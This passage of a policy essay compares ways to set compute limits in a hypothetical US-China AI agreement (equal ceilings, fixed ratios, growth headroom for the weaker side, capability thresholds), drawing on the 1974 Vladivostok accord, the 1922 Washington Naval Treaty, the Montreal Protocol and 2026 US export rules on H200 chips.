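The unequal stocks also matter if the agreement fails. A country that withdraws would start training at once on whatever chips it has. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other parties may act to ensure that the departing country can't build superintelligence. A government that has decided to cheat may not give notice. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving the chips in place may make breakout time too short, whereas destroying them and the factories that make them might stretch it to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because destroying them would deprive people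 of so much useful AI.

The draft could make the two countries' chip stocks more equal. Sales of AI chips between member countries would have a presumption of approval, so China could buy the Nvidia chips that American export controls now block. The presumption would not cover chip-making equipment, and the United States could veto its sale. The executive council could limit the world's annual chip production only if both governments agreed. China might therefore gain much more from the end of the chip embargo than from the equal limit on runs.

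### The Vladivostok accord of 1974

The United States and the Soviet Union set equal totals for their long-range nuclear forces several times, beginning in 1974. On November 24 of that year, President Gerald Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok on the outline of a treaty to replace the unequal freeze of 1972. Each side could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles, meaning intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, and could fit up to 1,320 of its missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). Ford announced the figures on December 2 and said equality was "the only basis on which an agreement was possible" (White House, *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States*, 1974).

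The accord combined two of the three bargains. *SALT Two* (Sloss, 1978), an assessment by a former State Department official, counts 2,548 Soviet delivery vehicles and 2,147 American ones in 1975. The ceiling of 2,400 lay between these totals, so the Soviet Union had to remove about 150 and the United States could add about 250. The MIRV limit was higher than what either side had. It left room for everything the United States planned, including ten new Trident submarines. The Soviet Union, which had not yet begun to deploy MIRVs, could add about 120 MIRV-equipped missiles a year for eleven years.

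Equal numbers had some advantages. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, credits the negotiations over them with settling several long disputes. Moscow had wanted compensation for American aircraft based in Europe, for British and French submarines and for its own geography, and the two sides also had to deal with the greater lifting power of Soviet missiles. Equal ceilings let them stop trying to work out how much each difference should count. They also raised the standing of the Soviet Union, which was behind in MIRVs. Sloss points out that the accord gave it formal parity years before it could achieve actual parity. China would get the same benefit from a ceiling of 100, even if it needed years to reach it.

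But critics thought the ceilings were so high that they limited very little. Senator Henry Jackson, whose amendment had demanded equality, wanted the agreement renegotiated. Aviation Week (1974) wrote in an editorial that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated". Sloss agreed about American programs, although he thought even ceilings 25% lower would have made little strategic difference. The accord also did not limit the lifting power of missiles or the number of warheads on each, so both sides could keep making each permitted missile more destructive. Similarly, a ceiling on AI chips would not limit algorithms.

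A high ceiling can also become a target. When reporters asked Ford whether he meant to stay below 2,400, he said he did, but added that "we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling". Sloss reports that some critics thought the total would push the United States into expensive new programs just to reach it. The pressure might be far stronger for a laggard with a limit of 100 and a stock of 10.

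In *The Vladivostok Agreement*, Kissinger (1974) cited a projection that the United States would have 11,000 warheads in 1985 and the Soviet Union 8,000 or 9,000. Without the accord, he said, the Soviet Union might build between 11,000 and 20,000. He admitted that his government had set the limit on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) to fit its own minimum program. To get lower ceilings, Congress would first have to pay for a build-up large enough to make the Soviet Union want them. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought* put the cost at up to $10 billion.

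He also predicted that reductions would be much easier once a ceiling existed. The next step, the 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), was small. It kept the ceiling at 2,400 at first and lowered it to 2,250 from 1981. The United States had about 2,240 launchers by then, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, so it would not have had to remove any, while the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle about 250. The Senate never ratified the treaty. Deep cuts in long-range forces came only with the START I treaty of 1991, which required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads, according to Scher and colleagues.

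The 1974 precedent gives only limited support to a common ceiling on AI compute. The larger force then was about a fifth larger than the smaller one, and Moscow, which led in delivery vehicles, could meet the ceiling by scrapping about 6% of them, mostly old ones. A ceiling of 40 units would require the AI leader to give up 47% of its chips, most of them less than a year old. Moscow also had some reason to accept a cut because, as Kissinger's remark about the build-up suggests, Washington could otherwise have built more. China can't credibly threaten to pass America's 75 units soon, so it can offer little except its own restraint in return for an American cut.

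### What the leader would be giving up

The main objection to a common ceiling is that it takes most from whoever is ahead. At a ceiling of 5, the leader cuts fourteen units for every one the laggard cuts. Even a limit on training runs alone stops the leader from putting its extra chips to their best use, training better models than anyone else can. Inspection would also fall mostly on the leader, because it has more chips to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, describes a hypothetical future in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war over a coming superintelligence. The two governments then sign a mostly one-directional agreement, with China checking that American development stays slow.

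Scher and colleagues acknowledge that one drawback of their draft is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They answer that the lead is worth little if the race ends in human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from any other technology. They also think the lead is short, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

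The leader should sign if *d* is greater than *v*, where *d* is how much the agreement lowers the chance of catastrophe, allowing for cheating and the possibility that the agreement collapses, and *v* is the value of the lead as a fraction of what a catastrophe would destroy. If the agreement cuts the risk from 10% to 4%, *d* is 0.06, and the leader should sign unless its lead is worth more than 6% of what a catastrophe would destroy. If the risk was only 0.1% to begin with, almost any lead is worth keeping. Governments that disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about the treaty, however well it is drafted. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

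The safety argument supports a common ceiling on training runs much more strongly than a common ceiling on national chip stocks. If runs above 10^25 FLOP are too dangerous, both countries have to stay below that threshold, and a higher limit for the leader would defeat the purpose. The same reasoning doesn't apply to stocks, because inspectors who can verify what chips are doing can stop a dangerous run in a country with 75 units as well as in one with 10. The leader can therefore ask why it should scrap 35 units for the sake of symmetry. The laggard can answer that a rival with 75 units will be far ahead on the day the agreement breaks down. That is an argument about the balance of power, and whether parity would be safer is a separate question.

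## The case for a fixed ratio

A fixed ratio lets the leader stay ahead while both sides give something up. If a leader with 75 units of compute and a laggard with 10 both agree to halve, the leader gives up 37.5 units and the laggard 5, and the leader still has 7.5 times as much. Under a common ceiling of 40, the leader would give up about as much, 35 units, but the laggard would give up nothing and could catch up. A leader that fears both the technology and its rival therefore has more reason to agree to a fixed ratio than to a common ceiling.

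Like a freeze, a fixed ratio would also give the laggard some protection, by stopping it from falling further behind in relative terms. A ratio is easier to adjust than a freeze because the laggard's limit moves automatically with the leader's, but the absolute gap widens whenever the limits rise.

Negotiators can base the ratio on what each side already has, as they did for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty is the main test of the idea because it set unequal limits for rival powers and lasted 14 years.

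### Hughes's proposal to stop building

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that were the strongest warships of the day. President Warren Harding invited them, along with France and Italy, to a conference in Washington. At the opening session on November 12, his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building capital ships at once and start no new ones for at least ten years.

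Hughes's speech, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), gave four principles. The powers would abandon their building programs, scrap some older ships, take existing strength into account when setting limits, and measure each navy by its capital ship tonnage, with smaller warships allowed in proportion. The Spectator (1921) reported that the plan would scrap 66 ships and leave Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. Hughes named the ships in the same speech, so no navy had time to improve its ratio by starting new ones.

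American naval planners first calculated limits from the navy's needs, and the result would have enlarged the fleet. Hughes rejected that approach for Japan as well. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he argued that setting ratios by "general assumptions of national needs" would restart competitive building. A government can exaggerate its needs more easily than the number of ships it has.

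The five powers signed on February 6, 1922. These are the main figures from the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922):

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Eventual limit on capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
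| Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship limits for Britain, the United States and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. Britain began with about 580,000 tons to America's 501,000, and the two were to become equal only as new ships replaced old ones. With a few exceptions, replacement could not begin for ten years, and a ship had to be 20 years old before a new one took its place.

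The United States gave up the most, 771,000 tons of built or planned capital ships, compared with 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). This was nearly three-fifths of what the United States and Japan would each otherwise have had, and about half of what Britain would have had. Each country therefore gave up a similar proportion of its fleet despite the large differences in tonnage, as is supposed to happen under a ratio.

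### Japan's 70% and the Pacific bases

Japanese naval planners wanted at least 70% of American strength, and American planners would accept no more than 60%, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, told the press that Japan's geography justified slightly more than 60%. Hughes answered that existing strength put Japan nearer to 50%, so 60% was generous. His count gave credit for partly built ships, which helped the United States because it had 15 under construction and Japan had seven.

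The two sides also argued over the battleship *Mutsu*, which Japan wanted to keep. In a statement carried by the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes said that keeping it would change the tonnage only slightly but would make a considerable difference to Japan's fighting strength. To restore the balance, the United States would complete two modern ships and scrap two older ones. Britain won the right to build two new ships and would scrap four. Both limits rose by 5%, from Hughes's proposed 500,000 and 300,000 tons to 525,000 and 315,000, so the ratio stayed the same.

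Katō accepted 60% but wanted something in return. After he talked privately with the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, on December 1, the powers agreed to ban new fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. The ban covered American islands such as Guam and the Philippines, British Hong Kong, and Japanese islands including Formosa. It exempted Hawaii, Australia and New Zealand.

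Japan accepted the lower number because of this. A fleet fights badly when it is thousands of miles from a dock that can repair it, so with a fleet 60% the size of America's and no new American bases nearby, Japan would have the advantage in its own waters. Arms Control Wonk quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who thought the treaty gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

All three governments also wanted to save money. British output had fallen by 9.7% in 1921, the US Senate was pressing for cuts in naval spending, and Japan's prime minister told its parliament that the conference would leave a small surplus. An arms race also looked worse to Britain and Japan. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) quotes Harding's private threat that the United States would "go to it" if it came to a race. Katō said "We are simply not up to it" and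 saw no point in trying to compete.

### Cruisers, the London treaty and Japan's withdrawal

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser, the next largest type of warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers. Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships in proportion to the large ones, but he put this off, and the powers never settled it at Washington. According to Arms Control Wonk, competition moved into heavy cruisers and submarines, so the ten-year building holiday was "a fiction".

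American export controls on AI chips had a similar flaw. They limited the performance of each chip but not the number sold, so Nvidia could sell China large quantities of the H20.

Aircraft carriers developed differently, because the treaty did limit their total tonnage. The U.S. Navy notes that in 1922 the navies had filled most of their battleship allowance but little of their carrier allowance. The treaty let each country convert two unfinished capital ships into large carriers instead of scrapping them to meet the battleship limit. When Japanese carrier aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the American battleships there served mainly as targets, although the powers had chosen such ships as the measure of a navy.

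The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed much of the gap for the United States, Britain and Japan. It limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines by total tonnage and put off new capital ships until after 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows. It also revised the ratios, giving Japan about 60% of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Combined, these gave Japan almost exactly the 70% it had wanted in 1921, though it did not get that ratio in battleships.

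The London treaty also had an escape clause, known as the escalator. If a country not bound by the limits built enough ships to threaten a party's security, that party could exceed its limits after telling the other parties, who could then expand in proportion.

In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required for withdrawal. Under the treaty's terms, one country's withdrawal ended it for everyone, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

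### What the ratio caused and what politics caused

The cruiser race happened because the treaty limited too few kinds of ship, not because it used a ratio. Equal ceilings on battleships would have left the navies just as free to build cruisers, with the same reason to do so.

The ratio had more to do with Japan's departure. Its navy had never stopped wanting 70%, and opponents of the treaty could easily complain that it publicly ranked Japan below two other powers. But the ratio can't explain the timing, since Japan accepted 60% in 1922 and left in 1934, after the London treaty had improved its position.

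Maurer and Maurer mostly blame politics. The Depression turned Americans' attention to problems at home. Japanese naval leaders stopped believing that the United States would build the ships it could afford, so Katō's reason for accepting an inferior fleet disappeared. Maurer and Maurer use this history to argue for a stronger American military today, but American building plans support their account. In 1936 the United States did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who negotiated the London treaty, later blamed the lack of ships on Congress, the president and public opinion rather than on the treaty.

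This matters for any ratio, because a treaty fixes the ratio between limits, while the actual balance depends on what each side builds. If the leader leaves part of its allowance unused, the laggard can catch up without breaking any rule, and may also conclude that it would do better with no agreement.

The leader's threat to build is more believable in AI than it was in the 1930s, because American companies are already adding most of the world's new compute with private money and don't need Congress to vote for each data center. But the financial motive to accept a limit is weaker. A limit on battleships saved money, while a limit on AI chips would cost both countries revenue they could otherwise expect.

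### Today's ratio or 10:3

Even today's ratio is open to dispute. The counts cited so far imply a ratio between 5 to 1 and 9 to 1, while *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) estimates that it is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If the leader has 75 units, a ratio of 5 to 1 gives the laggard 15 units and 12 to 1 gives it about 6. A laggard that actually has 10 could therefore gain 5 units or lose about 4, depending on which estimate the negotiators use.

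They would also have to decide whether to count chips on order, as Hughes counted unfinished ships. Counting them would probably favor the United States again. If they announced in advance that they would base the ratio on existing stocks, both sides would have the same reason to rush to add chips as before a freeze.

A milder ratio, such as 10:3, would let the laggard narrow the lead. The cost to each side depends on where they set the level as well as on the ratio. This table starts from 75 and 10:

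| Ratio | Laggard's limit if the leader stays at 75 | Leader's limit if the laggard stays at 10 | Limits if the total stays at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 1 (today's) | 10 | 75 | 75 / 10 |
| 5 to 1 | 15 | 50 | 71 / 14 |
| 10:3 | 22.5 | 33 | 65 / 20 |
| 10:6 (Washington's) | 45 | 17 | 53 / 32 |

In the 10:3 row, the leader can keep all its compute, give up 13% to hold the total constant, or give up more than half to reach the ratio without the laggard growing. If the leader stays at 75 units, the laggard may add 12.5 units, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than China's estimated stock.

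If the leader is held at 75 units, fixing today's ratio amounts to a freeze. Over a year, the leader forgoes 120 units of expected growth and the laggard forgoes 16. With a ratio of 10:3, the leader still forgoes 120 units, but the laggard forgoes only 3.5. The leader might reasonably object that a rule that barely slows its rival hardly limits both sides. The laggard would still have less than a third as much compute as the leader, and might reply that it has no reason to accept permanent inferiority in return for a smaller share.

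The naval precedent supports a ratio close to today's. Hughes started from a figure nearer 50% and offered 60%, so he raised Japan's share by at most a fifth. An increase of a fifth would raise the laggard's limit from 10 to 12 when the leader has 75, a ratio of about 6 to 1. A ratio of 10:3 more than doubles the laggard's relative position, so negotiators could not defend it as a rounded version of the existing balance. They would need a different argument for it, or a concession outside the ratio, like the one Japan received on Pacific bases. Looser American export controls could be that concession, since they would help China without changing its limit.

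Some Americans already propose using ratios to set export policy, without a treaty. Phillips-Robins and Tan would aim for an American compute advantage of 8 or 9 to 1, a little below their estimate of the current ratio, so that American firms could sell some chips to China. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on competition with China, wants to allow sales only while the United States has at least ten times as much compute as China.

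Moolenaar's rule would let China's stock grow by a fifth if the estimate of 12 to 1 is right, but would allow no sales if the estimate of 75 to 10 is right. He wants intelligence agencies to calculate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that a mistake would then affect a year's orders of chips that stay in use for several years.

### The American cap on chip sales to China

The nearest thing to a ratio in force is an American export rule of January 15, 2026, which Washington adopted on its own and can change without China's consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets companies apply to sell China certain older AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Washington had previously presumed it would refuse such applications. Sales of each chip to China may not exceed half of its sales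 for use in the United States, counted from when the chip first went on sale.

The rule limits sales of the H200, so it doesn't fix the ratio between the two countries' total stocks of chips. It doesn't count the chips China makes or smuggles, or the newer Nvidia and Google chips that account for most of the recent growth in America's stock. The national ratio could be 5 to 1, 10 to 1 or almost anything else under a two-to-one limit on H200 sales.

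In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favors tight controls, estimated how many chips China could buy under the rule. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, roughly 85% of them to American users, so China could buy up to 850,000. Including AMD's chip raises the total to about 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. If Washington licensed every type of chip that the rule newly allows, the total could reach 2.3 million.

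An H200 performs as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these estimates come to about 4.5 and 11.5 units. They would raise the laggard from 10 units to 14.5 or 21.5. With the leader at 75, the larger total would give a ratio close to 10:3. But American buyers have moved on to newer chips, so the number of H200s that China may buy has stopped growing while the American stock of compute continues to grow. The rule therefore allows China a shrinking fraction of American compute, whereas a true fixed ratio would keep that fraction constant.

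China has bought far less than the rule allows. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August the first chips were reaching China under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each approved company, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

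On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on October 25. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no sales of licensed chips to China.

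The cap appears to remain in force. A broader American rule on chips and data centers took effect on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list repeal of the cap among the changes. For now, Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology restricts sales more than Washington's 50% cap does.

### Finding a unit like tonnage

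One objection to a compute ratio is that AI has no equivalent of tonnage. In 1922 a navy had a few dozen capital ships. They took years to build, were hard to hide, and could be compared by displacement. AI chips are small and numerous, and new chips can make old ones obsolete within a few years.

Tonnage was not simple to measure, however. The five powers had to define a standard ton and a standard condition for weighing a ship, with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel. Ships already in service kept the ratings their own governments had given them. The argument over the *Mutsu* also showed that two ships of similar weight could differ greatly in fighting strength. The powers partly addressed this by limiting the size of guns and restricting how navies could rebuild old ships. Tonnage was good enough to bargain with, and the powers used it for 14 years.

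Standardized chip performance could play the same role. American export rules already use a unit called total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The 50% cap compares sales in this unit, and the November rule requires a license for chips in data centers that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units, or about 760 H100s. Before each export of H200s, an independent American laboratory has to confirm the chips' specifications, and it may test a sample from each batch. The same methods could work for Chinese chips if Beijing let inspectors sample them.

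The unit leaves out things that matter, as tonnage did. An H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the 910C, but 50% more memory bandwidth, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. If China filled its limit entirely with 910Cs, it could hold about 14% more of them under a limit measured in bandwidth than under one measured in processing power. Washington addressed this in the January rule by setting separate maximums for both, much as the naval powers limited guns as well as tons.

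A 14% error in converting between chips matters less than an error in counting them. In 2025 the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated about 800,000. A ratio requires a believable count of both countries' chips, and that requires inspections whatever unit is used.

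## The case for giving the weaker side room to grow

A leader that refuses to scrap chips and a laggard that refuses a freeze may still agree that the leader will hold its compute steady or add to it slowly, while the laggard may grow to a stated level or for a stated time. A high common ceiling also leaves the laggard room to grow, but only as a side effect. With an explicit allowance for growth, the two governments negotiate how much room the laggard gets, and the leader offers it in return for the laggard's signature and for inspections.

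Room to grow can be a smaller concession by the leader than it seems. In the 75-to-10 example, an allowance of 15 units raises the laggard's limit to 25. With no agreement and 2.6-fold annual growth, the laggard would hold 26 units after a year, so the allowance permits nearly all of that year's growth. The limit significantly restricts the laggard only from the second year, when unrestricted growth would have taken it to 68 units.

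### Three forms of headroom

A fixed allowance lets the laggard add a set amount, *h*, to the compute it already has. A faster growth rate lets the leader's compute grow each year by a factor of *G* and the laggard's by a larger factor, *g*. A delayed start freezes the leader at once and the laggard after *D* years, and caps the laggard's compute at *K* until then. The values in this table are illustrative.

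| Form | Leader's limit after *t* years | Laggard's limit after *t* years | Example | Limits after one year | Limits after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowance | *L* | *l* + *h* | *h* = 15 | 75 / 25 | 75 / 25 |
| Faster growth | *L* × *G*^*t* | *l* × *g*^*t* | *G* = 1.1, *g* = 1.5 | 82.5 / 15 | 100 / 34 |
| Delayed start | *L* | *K* until year *D*, then whatever it holds | *K* = 30, *D* = 2 | 75 / 30 | 75 / 30 at most |

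With the growth rates in the second row, the gap widens from 65 units to 68 over two years before it starts to close, and the laggard draws level after six and a half years. A leader that doesn't want the laggard to catch up has to include in the agreement a date or a ratio at which the laggard's faster growth rate ends.

The delayed start depends heavily on its cap, because without one a laggard growing 2.6-fold a year would overtake the frozen leader in just over two years. A delay also gives the laggard a reason to build quickly, since one that grew by only 50% a year would be frozen at 22.5 units when the two years ran out.

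### The ten-year delay in the Montreal Protocol

The closest working precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The United Nations Environment Programme weights each tonne by how much ozone the chemical destroys, much as analysts convert chips to H100-equivalents. Developing countries consumed about 131,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986, and other countries consumed about 918,000. That ratio of 7 to 1 is close to the present ratio of American to Chinese compute.

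The original text, in UNEP's *Article 5*, covered any developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. Such a country could delay every control by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs", as long as it stayed below that limit. Its later cuts would start from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. This is a delayed start with a cap, although a per-person cap would suit a country with four times America's population.

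According to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012), negotiators argued hard over whether to apply controls to developing countries at all. They wanted every country in the treaty because the damage was global, but they accepted that developing countries had done little to cause it and had little money to spend on it. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty gave those that still wanted CFCs a reason to join. Western producers also kept some business. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* reports that industrialized countries could retain 10% of their production capacity after 1995, mainly to supply countries still in the grace period.

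The delay was not enough to bring developing countries in, and two years later fewer than 10 of more than 140 had ratified. In 1990 the Chinese and Indian delegations drafted terms that added money and technology to the delay, and the parties created the Multilateral Fund that year. Developed countries provided about $240 million for its first three years to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Developed and developing countries had equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* reports that China became the largest recipient and describes the fund as pivotal to ratification. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) also credits the fund, along with the rules for transferring replacement technology.

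Under the amended text, also in UNEP's *Article 5*, developing countries' ability to comply depends on that help. A country that can't meet its obligations because the money or technology is inadequate may notify the other parties, who must then meet to consider the case before they can start non-compliance proceedings against it.

### What developing countries did with the delay

These are the figures that UNEP later compiled for CFCs, in weighted tonnes:

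| | 1986 | 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries' production | 56,000 | 110,000 | +96% |
| Developing countries' consumption | 131,000 | 140,000 | +7% |
| Other countries' production | 1,002,000 | 48,000 | −95% |
| Other countries' consumption | 918,000 | 24,000 | −97% |

Consumption in the developing countries rose by about 1% of the amount the other countries cut. The developing countries' cap of 0.3 kilograms per person came to 1.3 million tonnes for 4.4 billion people, more than the world's consumption of CFCs and halons in 1986. In 1997 they used about 14% of that cap.

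Developing countries made 43% as much CFC as they consumed in 1986 and 79% as much in 1997, so they used the delay largely to replace imports with their own output. China might well do the same with a chip allowance and fill as much of it as possible with Huawei chips. The late baseline also gave producers a reason to keep output high. The Union of International Associations warned in its encyclopedia that production levels in 1995 to 1997 would inflate what developing countries could make for years afterwards.

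Developing countries had still virtually phased out CFCs by 2011. The timetable in UNEP's *Annex A* required them to freeze CFCs in July 1999, halve them by 2005 and end them by 2010, fourteen years after everyone else. Their consumption in 1999 was already 24% below the baseline, according to UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on Information Provided by the Parties* (2001).

Part of the demand moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also harm the ozone layer. Developing countries consumed more than four times as much of them in 1999 as in 1989. The parties then wrote a second delayed schedule for HCFCs, running to 2030, and a third for hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases. China, now the world's second-largest economy, still qualifies for a delay. A leader that offers temporary headroom should expect the laggard to ask for more when it expires.

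### How chips differ from CFCs

This case resembles a compute agreement in some respects. The side with less had done little to create the problem. The side with more wanted the other side to join the agreement and controlled technology that the other side needed.

But expanding CFC production gave no country a military advantage, so Washington could accept China's new factories without fearing for its own security. Compute can run drones and analyze intelligence. The harm from CFCs also came from the world total, so growth in a few small consumers hardly mattered when the large ones were cutting. With AI, restraint by the stronger side would not offset one dangerous training run by the weaker side, so an agreement that gave the weaker side room to grow its compute stock would still need a common ceiling on training runs.

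Substitutes for CFCs also existed or soon would. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, publicly supported global limits in 1986, before the treaty. No chip company has a product that offers the benefits of compute without the dangers. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, makes a similar point about AI and contrasts a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. Comparing a market with a company's share value exaggerates the difference, but three clusters of 100,000 H100s each would cost about as much as the whole CFC market.

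The least obvious difference is that the Montreal Protocol limited how much CFC a country could use each year. Countries needed a new allowance every year, so the parties could shrink it on schedule. Chips keep working for years, so once the weaker side has used its room to grow, the stronger side can take it back only by getting the weaker side to switch machines off.

### Paying a rival to catch up

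The leader objects that headroom helps its main competitor just when the leader has stopped growing. Suppose the agreement collapses and both sides start the forbidden run of 60 unit-months from the earlier example. If the laggard has 10 units, the leader finishes 5.2 months ahead. If the laggard has 25, it finishes in 2.4 months and the leader's margin falls to 1.6 months. The first 15 units of headroom therefore remove more than two-thirds of the leader's margin, and the next 50 remove only what is left.

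A formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A follower six months behind in capability takes 12 months to catch up in the standard case, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it from breaking out then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These are the effects of full parity in compute. An allowance of 15 units should have smaller effects, though the arithmetic above suggests that much of the loss comes early.

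One argument for giving the weaker side room to grow is that it will catch up anyway. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that export controls only delay China in getting more compute, and that each tenfold increase in compute yields much less than a tenfold increase in performance. On this view, room to grow lets China have compute it would eventually get, and the United States gets inspections and a cap in return.

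Evidence since then gives less support to the first half of the argument. If the leader added 120 units in a year, the laggard would reach only 22 units with smuggling and 14 without it, based on the ratios that the Institute for Progress projected. In either case, it couldn't reach a limit of 25 within the year unless the leader sold it chips. Room to grow is worth little to China under tight export controls, so Beijing would probably ask for export licenses too. Those licenses would also give Washington some control over how the growth happens.

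### Attaching conditions to growth

The simplest condition is that the laggard must pass inspections before its limit rises. An allowance of *h* could be split into *n* equal parts, with one part granted after each inspection. If the laggard's limit starts at *l*, it would be *l* + *hk*/*n* after *k* inspections. With *l* = 10, *h* = 15 and *n* = 3, the limit would rise from 10 to 15 after a verified inventory of the laggard's chips, then to 20 and 25 after later inspections.

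The parties to the Montreal Protocol had a weak version of this. A country with only temporary developing-country status could lose that status, and its ten-year delay, if it failed to report its data. In 2001, UNEP still listed twelve countries with temporary status, nine of which had reported no data for 1986 to 1999. All nine had asked for help, which the rules accepted as grounds for an extension. A leader that sold chips to the laggard could impose a quicker sanction by withholding the next shipment, but this would not affect chips the laggard made at home.

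The leader could also restrict what the new chips do. Under the treaty Scher describes, monitored chips could run existing models and small experiments but not large training runs. He compares the wider bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Inspectors might enforce the limit on training by slowing the connections between small groups of chips, for example groups of 64. A large training run must constantly pass updates between groups, whereas running a finished model needs little communication. Scher describes these methods as early-stage research, and better ways of training across slow connections could defeat them. The limit would also restrict military use much less than it restricts training, because an army could still run existing models on the chips.

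Some compensation doesn't have to involve chips. In the one-directional agreement imagined in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, China might get the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic gains. Compensation of this kind is closer to what the Multilateral Fund did, and it leaves the weaker side's training capacity unchanged.

Reversal is the hardest condition to write. Washington can't recall chips from a building in Inner Mongolia, but the agreement could let the leader resume growth as soon as the laggard withdrew. At its old pace, the leader would need about ten weeks to add 15 units and restore the original gap of 65. Restoring the original ratio would take almost a year, even if the laggard added no compute in that time. Both figures assume that chip factories had kept running and that buildings were ready.

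The weaker side could instead rent its extra compute in data centers outside its territory, where the host could cut off access. But China's government has been reluctant to let in Nvidia's H200 chips, so it may not be much attracted by growth that Washington could switch off.

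## The case for limits set by what models can do

A capability threshold bans models with certain dangerous abilities but does not limit chips, so the two governments avoid most of the argument over how many chips each may own.

The argument for capability limits is that a model is dangerous because of what it can do. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is equally dangerous whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train. A compute ceiling would miss the version trained with less compute. It would also block some harmless models, since a developer could spend 10^26 FLOP on a video generator with no ability that anyone fears.

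A ban on an ability also doesn't go out of date when training needs less compute. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the governments set a ceiling of 10^25. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, developers will be able to train that model under the ceiling in a little over two years.

The threshold is the same for both sides, but it restricts the leader first. The leader has to stop there while the laggard catches up. A laggard six months behind gives up nothing during those six months, and by the end its models are as capable as the leader's. The leader can still run more copies of the permitted models, and its companies can still earn money from their chips, so it loses less than it would by scrapping half of those chips.

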